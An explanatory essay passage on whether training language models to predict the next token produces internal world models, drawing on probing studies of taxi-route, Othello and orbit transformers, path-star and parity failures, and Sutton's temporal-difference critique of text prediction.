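Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's trips implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a trip. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct trips at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model did not simply have the right map and make occasional slips.

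### The map inside the taxi model

That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside it. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern, then used these patterns to locate the taxi on new trips. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time. Probes also recovered which intersection a given move leads to in 89% of cases.

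They then "teleported" the taxi, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its true position and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move would finish the trip. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that was right for the false position. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

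The model made errors because its internal representation of its position on the map was sometimes wrong. It packs the patterns for about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. On a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test. Beckmann and colleagues also rechecked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model represented the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that had failed that test.

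Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That score is still well short of 1, so the repair was only partial.

The models trained on shortest paths are the clearest case here of excellent prediction without a good map. They almost never predicted an illegal turn on ordinary trips, and they usually found the best route. But only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in one model, and 17.1% in the other.

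Beckmann and colleagues think the training data matters most in determining whether a map forms. The training data also mattered in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues tested Li's networks, the one trained on random games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves. Random routes and games include situations that sensible drivers and good players avoid. But the random data sets were also much larger, 39 times larger in the taxi study, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes a related criticism of this whole line of research, that the tasks are too complex to tell which statistical features of the data produce the structure inside the network.

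The training objective also affects how much of the map a model learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) added a second task to next-token prediction, in which the network predicts its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models trained on random walks. Their probes recovered 94.8% of street connections from the model with the extra task and 81.9% from the model trained on next-token prediction alone.

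### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also covers motion that Kepler's description does not, such as objects falling on Earth.

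Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, 20 billion tokens in all, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

To test for Newton's law, they gave the model a small number of examples of a new task and watched how it generalised. If it already organised orbits by mass, position and velocity, it should have picked up the force law easily. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense.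 One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so the orbits may have contained little information about that mass. But the positions give the distance directly, and three of the five formulas still omit the distance.

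Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear readout of position from the token vectors reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to past positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own errors.

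On a simpler set of orbits, what probes could recover from the model depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. With just the last two, the R² for the forces rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they give the planet's location and velocity, but they are too few to fit an ellipse to its past path.

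The ellipse-fitting models made better predictions because a long history averages out noise. Selecting the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant picking a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. The ellipse is still a true description of an orbit, so their long-context models had learned the orbit's shape, though not the law that produces it.

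### Why the same loss can hide different mechanisms

Two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, whether they compute the probabilities from a map, from rules that work on common routes or from a mixture of the two. The difference appears only when something such as a detour, an edit or a new task takes the network outside its usual data.

A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves, and this shortcut turns up repeatedly. The orbit study trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones.

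They also labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, trained the models on a few examples and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one starting from random parameters scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the model more likely to rely on the board when learning a new task. However, these models were weaker than Othello-GPT, and their top predictions were legal moves only about 90% of the time.

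This is compatible with the editing experiments, which change the board to test whether the network uses it to choose moves. The labelling experiment tests whether further training on something else will draw on the board, and a network can pass one test and fail the other. Grouping by legal moves can also exist alongside a good map. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. In a smaller model followed through training, this grouping appeared before the model could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The grouping also made confusing two intersections less serious, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is then often legal at the right one.

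The orbit study notes that researchers who analysed a network trained on Othello found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules with no single procedure behind them. These rules can produce the right board almost every time on data like the training data, but they aren't guaranteed to work on other data.

Sutskever's argument requires that a model that predicts text well also represents whatever produced the text. These experiments show that this is sometimes true, as with models trained on random Othello games and random walks, but that a model can predict just as well without such a representation.

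### Line breaks in Claude

Each of these networks learned from a single artificial source. The Anthropic study that Alexander cites, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

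This is harder than it looks, because a language model receives each token as an ID number, which doesn't show how many characters the token contains. To count the characters in a line, Claude must have learned the lengths of tokens. It also has to check whether the next word will fit.

The model builds its character count from rough estimates made by several attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for words that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97. Other heads then compare the count with the line width, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. Finally, the model combines the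 remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering Claude's internal character count. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". They could change whether Claude predicted a line break by replacing the count with the one for a different position. When they erased the six dimensions that carry the count, Claude's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

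So a large model trained on real text also builds and uses an internal quantity that nobody gave it. However, this quantity describes the page, and is much simpler than the plot of a novel or the motives of its characters. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the same skill in a small transformer as it trained. The internal count formed fairly suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Erasing the count made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage as the count formed.

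## Two small tasks that next-token training fails to learn

When a language model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this dooms language models. His slides from a seminar at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

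$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has no errors 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end, and that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that learn from video, audio and other data.

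Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes real systems, because it assumes that errors are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Even imperfect correction makes a large difference. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens but later repairs 95% of those errors, a 1,000-token answer ends up correct 61% of the time.

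### When imitation need not get worse with length

LeCun's formula also keeps the error rate fixed as answers get longer. Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings, suggests that the rate may not stay fixed. Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning in which the writer is the expert. In the older theory, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's could grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can lead to situations that the expert never faced.

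Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a better bound for learners trained with the same logarithmic loss as language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is now the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so limiting the chance that they ever disagree is enough to limit the difference in reward. Minimizing the loss over whole sequences limits that chance. In effect, the error rate per token falls as the sequences get longer.

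The bound does not depend on length only if the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step (as a transformer does), and if the total reward does not grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, imitators did not get noticeably worse as the episodes lengthened. They did get worse at closing long sequences of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert. Ordinary text doesn't fit the conditions well, since people don't always write the same thing in the same situation and no network represents them exactly. The theorem therefore shows that errors don't have to compound with length, but it doesn't establish that language models avoid the problem.

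Performance on long tasks is more direct evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If a model completed half of the tasks that take it 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), then under LeCun's formula it would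 make one fatal error in about 144,000 tokens, far less often than one in 100.

The models did less well on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America notes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Developers have also trained these models with reinforcement learning, and the models can often test their work as they go. The growth of their time horizons is good evidence that a system can complete long tasks while writing one token at a time, but it doesn't show that next-token training alone would have been enough.

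### A path with one hard step

The compounding argument assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, whose small errors then add up. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simple task on which training fails to produce an accurate predictor.

The task uses a graph with several arms leading out from one centre, which they call a path-star graph. Take one with three arms:

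- 7 → 12 → 31 → 5
- 7 → 40 → 8 → 22
- 7 → 63 → 19 → 77

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (22). The model has to write the path 7, 40, 8, 22. The numbers change with every example, so the model cannot memorise the route.

The task is easy to solve backwards, because only 8 leads to 22, only 40 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 40. A model could trace this route internally and then write it in reverse.

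Ordinary next-token training lets the model avoid doing so. At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model has to predict 8, its input already contains 40, so it can look up the connection that starts with 40 and copy the other end. It can get from 8 to 22 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

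The step from 7 to 40 is the only one that requires a choice. Copying is easy to learn, so the later tokens soon contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the model has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. A search with one wrong stage ends at an unrelated number and predicts no better than guessing, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 combinations might improve the prediction.

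Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples each. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with path lengths that include the centre:

| Arms | Path length | Chance | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Earlier tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
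| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Mamba, a network that is not a transformer, failed in the same way. When the researchers placed the trained models on a random arm, the models followed it to the end more than 95% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, wherever the goal was. A small transformer that received the correct first step rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of length 40, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

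The average loss can still be very low. A model that gives two arms equal probability and then copies perfectly has a loss of 1 bit on the first step and zero on the rest. Over a path of 20 tokens, that averages 0.05 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 1.04, even though half of the model's answers are wrong. The first token determines whether the answer is right but hardly affects the average, and the same is true of the culprit's name in a detective novel.

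### Two cures

One fix is to have the model write the path backwards, starting with the goal, so that it can find each token with a simple lookup. Training still uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and only the order of the answer changes.

The other cure is teacherless training, which replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder. The model then has no answer tokens to copy from and has to predict the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned the tokens nearest the goal first, which suggests that it discovered the backward route on its own. But this objective is hard to learn. The method failed on the longest path and on the graph with 20 arms, and among networks trained from random parameters, it worked only for a small transformer on the simplest graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes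 that the method did not work consistently.

GPT-2 Large performed at chance even when trained on the first step alone, so removing the later tokens was not enough for it to learn that step. The model could have learned the stages of the search from those tokens, but it doesn't when it can predict them by copying.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they acknowledge that a model which had already learned to find paths step by step might succeed. They suspect that a similar failure occurs with fiction. In their example, a man betrays his friend and later turns out to be a double agent. The author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model in training receives the betrayal first and can work out the explanation from it. Similarly, next-token training might teach a model to name the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel after reading the clues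 without teaching it to choose a culprit and then plant clues, though this remains a conjecture.

### Tasks with no easy order

A sequel, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), studied tasks with many right answers. In one, a hidden graph links parents to children. The model trains on triples that give two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new triples. The natural method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But the parent is easy to predict once both siblings are in the input, so the model never learns to choose it in advance. Instead, it has to learn which children are siblings, pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that means about 250,000 pairs, compared with only 5,000 links between parents and children.

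Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, adding a teacherless objective raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a similar task of finding triangles in a graph. Diffusion models, which start from a blank sequence and fill it in over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples.

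Putting the parent first would make the sibling task easy. No reordering would do the same for the triangles, or for two further tasks in which the model writes a shuffled list of connections that must form a circle or a line, because every part of those answers depends on the others. The failure is milder than on the path-star task. Next-token training learns something but uses its data inefficiently, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows.

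### Parity with and without working

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of failure in a task called parity. The input is a row of bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict it. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn to compute the product in a single step. Learning to multiply one bit at a time is much easier. For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the running products are 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and the last is the answer.

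The training data mixed long answers, which listed every running product, with short ones, which gave only the final result. In the main experiment, the inputs had 50 bits and 25% of the answers were long. After about 10 million examples of next-token training, a transformer was still right 50% of the time under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final token then raised its accuracy to 100% after comparatively few examples, and its answers grew from one token to 50.

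The transformer had already learned the long method. When it sampled from its probabilities, it wrote a long, correct answer 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time it wrote a short answer, which was a guess and was right half the time. Its overall accuracy was therefore 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%.

Greedy decoding concealed this. A long answer always begins by repeating the first bit, and a short one does so half the time by chance. When a quarter of answers are long, an answer that begins this way has a 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, chance of being long. Stopping is more likely than continuing, so the greedy model stops. If a share p of answers are long, the chance of continuing is 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds one half when p is above one third. The transformers' accuracy did jump at about that share.

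Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. In STaR, the simplest of the three algorithms tested, the model writes answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by next-token prediction. The checker keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, past the one-third threshold. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold takes six rounds, because the odds of a long answer double each time. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model. They also proved that next-token training alone leaves that model at chance under greedy decoding when the share is below one third.

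This works only if the model has learned the long method first. When the task was to multiply seven-digit numbers and only 10% of the examples showed the working, the model never learned it through next-token training, and reinforcement learning could not teach it either. The results were less clear on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a version in which 5% of the answers included working. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on full working, and then higher. Its later answers did not resemble the training examples, so it was probably drawing on its original pre-training.

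### Prediction, or one way of training it

A perfect next-token predictor would pass both tests, because the probability of any sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities. The path-star failure is therefore evidence against one way of training predictors, in which the network is given the correct earlier tokens in an order that puts the hardest decision first. The two fixes, changing the order of the tokens and hiding some of the input, are also forms of prediction.

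Parity is a less clear-cut case. The network could not compute the short answers in one step, but otherwise it matched the proportions in its data, which is what minimises the loss. The loss does not favour long answers for being right more often. That preference came from the reward, although STaR then trained the network with the same next-token loss as before. This fits the unification claim well, since the loss stayed the same and the data changed, but something other than prediction was needed to choose the data.

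Reinforcement learning would probably not help the path-star model in the same way. That model finds the right arm only by luck, so there is no better method for the reward to reinforce. A reward for the right arm also provides no more information than the correct first step, and training on that step alone failed. The model would need to sometimes write out the backward route before answering.

The path-star task weakens the understanding claim, at least as a claim about trained networks. Accurate prediction in this task requires working out the route, and a network that did so would have a lower loss, but ordinary training did not produce such a network.

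## Temporal-difference learning and Sutton's case against predicting text

In the parity task, the reward favoured right answers, which next-token prediction did not. But reinforcement learning also involves prediction, and did so long before language models. A chess program may get its only reward after 80 moves. If it learns only from the final result, it learns slowly and can't identify which moves helped, so it is useful to predict the result during the game.

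Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, described a way to learn such predictions in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). He imagined a forecaster who estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. The forecaster could wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead compares each forecast with the next one. If the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, Monday's forecast was probably too low, and the forecaster can start correcting it on Tuesday.

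### Correcting one prediction by the next

In reinforcement learning, the forecast is the value V of a state, meaning the expected return. After each step, the agent computes an error and moves its old prediction a little way towards the new evidence:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The first two terms of the error, the reward just received and the discounted value of the next state, add up to a new estimate of the return. The step size α sets how far the prediction moves toward that estimate.

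Suppose an agent gives its current state a value of 0.5. It acts, receives no reward and reaches a state with a value of 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the new estimate of the first state's value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a step size of 0.1, the agent updates the value to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522, so it has learned something without receiving any reward.

Repeated updates carry news of a reward backwards. Take three states that always follow one another, A, B and C, with a reward of 1 after C. All the values start at zero, the step size is 0.5 and there is no discounting:

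| Values after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 runs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 runs | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 runs | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Learning from the final result would have raised all three values on the first run. TD learning does better when luck affects the result. Suppose a program has won only 10% of its games from one position. It then reaches that position from a new one and happens to win. Learning from the final result would make the new position look excellent. TD learning moves the new position's value towards 0.1, which makes better use of the program's earlier games.

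The target in next-token prediction is always the actual next token in the training text, whereas the target in TD learning is partly the agent's own next prediction, which may be wrong. Both methods learn by reducing prediction errors, but TD learning isn't maximum likelihood estimation, and it can become unstable in some settings where the agent learns about one policy while following another.

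The prediction errors can also train the policy. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton gave the example of capturing a piece in chess. The capture raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move that led to it. In the policy gradient, δ takes the place of the final reward:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

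Gerald Tesauro used TD learning in the early 1990s to train TD-Gammon, a program that played backgammon about as well as the best human players. Sutton described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as largely a scaled-up version of the same process, although AlphaGo learned from the final results of games.

### Errors in the brain

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found a similar signal in the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), they compared TD errors with the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that were receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due. A TD error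 is likewise positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully predicted one and negative for a missing one.

In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether this signal causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons artificially as the reward arrived, the rats learned about the new cue too. Neuroscientists still disagree about the details. In 2022, for example, Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice fits better with a process that works backward from a reward to its likely causes.

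### Predicting signals other than reward

Nothing in the TD update requires the predicted signal to be a reward. In 2011, Sutton and several colleagues described a robot system called Horde, which learned what they called general value functions. Each one predicts the total of some signal C, given that the agent follows some policy π:

$$v_{\pi,\gamma,C}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, C_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

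For a robot, C might be a light sensor's reading, and the discount sets how far ahead the prediction extends. In the full version, the discount can depend on the state, so the sum can end when a particular event occurs. If C is 1 at every step until the robot hits a wall, and the policy is to drive straight ahead, the value is the expected number of steps before the collision. The robot can learn this from the parts of its experience in which it happened to be driving straight, without having to drive into the wall. Modayil, White and Sutton later had a robot learn about two thousand predictions of its own sensor readings at once, updating all of them more than ten times a second on a laptop.

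Next-token prediction fits this definition too. Let C be 1 if the next token is "stove" and 0 otherwise, and set the discount to zero. The value is then the probability that the next token is "stove", and the policy is the writer's. This supports the unification claim in its mathematical sense, but only weakly, because the definition covers almost any forecast. In these terms, Sutton objects to the choice of signal and policy.

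### MuZero and the predictions that planning needs

An agent that can predict a great many signals still has to decide which ones are worth predicting. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), planned its moves using the rules of each game, which its developers had built in. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has to learn its own model of the game. It has three parts:

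- A representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a board or some Atari screens, into an internal state.
- A dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- A prediction function takes an internal state and predicts the value and the policy.

To choose a move, MuZero runs the dynamics function forward from the current state to build a tree of simulated moves. Each search runs 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games, concentrating on moves that look promising. The number of times the search visits each move determines a new policy, which is usually better than the one the search started with.

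During training, the model imagines five steps along a sequence of moves that MuZero really played. The loss compares its predicted rewards with the real ones, its policy with the one from the search, and its value with a target. For board games the target is the final result. For Atari games it is a longer version of the TD target, which adds up n real rewards and then uses the search's value estimate ν:

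$$z_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this use of a later estimate as a change from AlphaZero, which learned from final results. Sutton appears to have been mistaken when he told Patel that AlphaZero used TD learning.

The policy part of MuZero's loss is cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use to predict the next token. In this respect MuZero is a next-move predictor, but its training targets come from its own search, whereas a language model's come from text written by people.

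MuZero is not trained to reconstruct the board or the screen, and its internal state does not have to match the real state of the game. Even so, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, which had no model. It also beat SimPLe, an earlier program that planned by predicting whole screens, in every game, although SimPLe was designed to learn from far less play.

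So an agent can plan extremely well while ignoring most of what it will see. Its model only has to correctly predict the reward that each sequence of actions leads to, which researchers call value equivalence. Next-token training gives the culprit's name the same weight as any other token, while MuZero's model would leave out almost everything in the novel if its only reward were for naming the culprit.

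However, predicting value alone was not enough. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed MuZero's search and trained it to predict only the value of each action in Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

A model that keeps only what matters for one reward may be of little use for another. If the aim of chess changed to losing all one's pieces, MuZero's values would be wrong, and its internal states might lack information that the new game needs. Patel raised a related point from the philosopher Toby Ord, that DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for each game. Sutton answered that the developers had not aimed to build one agent for all the games. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, by He, Moerland and Oliehoek, found that the learned model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those MuZero has followed. A model trained to predict text learns much that any one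 purpose doesn't need, but its training doesn't commit it to a purpose in advance.

### What Sutton accepts and what he rejects

Sutton thinks prediction is central to intelligence. The agent he described to Patel has a policy, a value function, a way of working out its current state from what it perceives, and a transition model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. It learns the transition model from everything it senses, including reward, which is a small but crucial part. This model is much broader than MuZero's, and Sutton wants it to deal with everyday questions as well as physics. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk in which Sutton gave the example "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

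Sutton rejects text as the thing to predict. He told Patel that people have a model of the world and that language models mimic people. Language models can predict what a person would say, but they "don't have the ability to predict what will happen." When Patel objected that next-token prediction does predict what comes next, Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say. In his terms, the token is an action, and a model of the world predicts what follows an action.

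He also argues that a language model has no goal. He doesn't count predicting tokens as one, because the predictions don't influence the tokens. Without a goal, in his view, nothing makes one reply better than another, and there is no truth for the model's knowledge to be about. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings more reward, and a prediction about the world is right if the predicted thing happens, so the agent can check both against its own experience.

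Sutton thinks this checking should never stop. A language model's parameters don't change when a user says something unexpected. Patel pointed out that models do adapt to their context, for instance by switching to another approach when one fails on a maths problem. The ideal predictor of a two-state source does the same on a small scale, since it revises its belief after every letter while its update rule stays fixed. But a language model loses what it has learned this way when the text leaves its context, and Sutton wants new knowledge to go into the weights.

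In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from August 2026, Sutton said that the phrase "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary, because all learning is continual. He bases this on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Developers can't teach an agent in advance about the particular people it will work with. He therefore called training on synthetic data "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...*, he was objecting to simulating other people's minds and the physical world. The objection applies less to maths and code, where a program can check the answers.

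David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton also argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human reasoning limits an agent. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates them can't do.

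Human judges impose a similar limit. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on how the cake tastes to someone who eats it. They call such a reward grounded because it measures the effect of the agent's action.

### Text as a record of what happened

Sutton's claim that a language model learns only what people say is too strong. The model takes no actions during pre-training, but many of the tokens it predicts are records of events, such as temperatures in a weather log, the results of clinical trials or the output of a program. Knowing what tends to happen helps the model predict those tokens well.

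The Othello experiments are direct evidence on this point. Othello-GPT trained only on players' moves, which Sutton would class as actions, yet it learned how each move changes the board. That knowledge is a transition model in Sutton's sense. Patel argues more generally in a later essay that refusing to call such a representation a world model would mean defining the term by how a system acquired the representation instead of by what the system can do.

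But the taxi experiments support Sutton. The models that failed on detours had trained on the shortest routes, which seldom or never show the consequences of a wrong turn.

Records of other people's actions can also mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug helps. A model that predicts these records accurately will predict death more often for patients who took the drug. An agent that could give the drug to randomly chosen patients would learn its effect. A model could also learn this from a published report of such a trial, but someone else would have to run the trial first.

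### Learning from their own actions

Sutton's complaint about goals applies to pre-training, but developers now also train many models on the outcomes of their own answers, with large gains on tasks that a program can check. Patel gave the example of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model has the goal of finding the proof. But he said mathematics is a special case because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience.

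Silver and Sutton are less dismissive. They see reinforcement learning on maths problems, and on code that a model runs and checks itself, as early signs of the change they want. In July 2026, 金 (2026) reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that Sutton said AI agents are letting the field return to learning from experience.

This training still differs from what Sutton describes. It usually changes only the policy. When a language model runs a command and reads the output, developers generally exclude the output from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict what its command would do. The reward also provides little information. Patel, who defends language models on most points, concedes that a model may learn roughly one bit from an answer of tens of thousands of tokens. He thinks animals learn much more from the same amount of experience because they also learn from what they observe.

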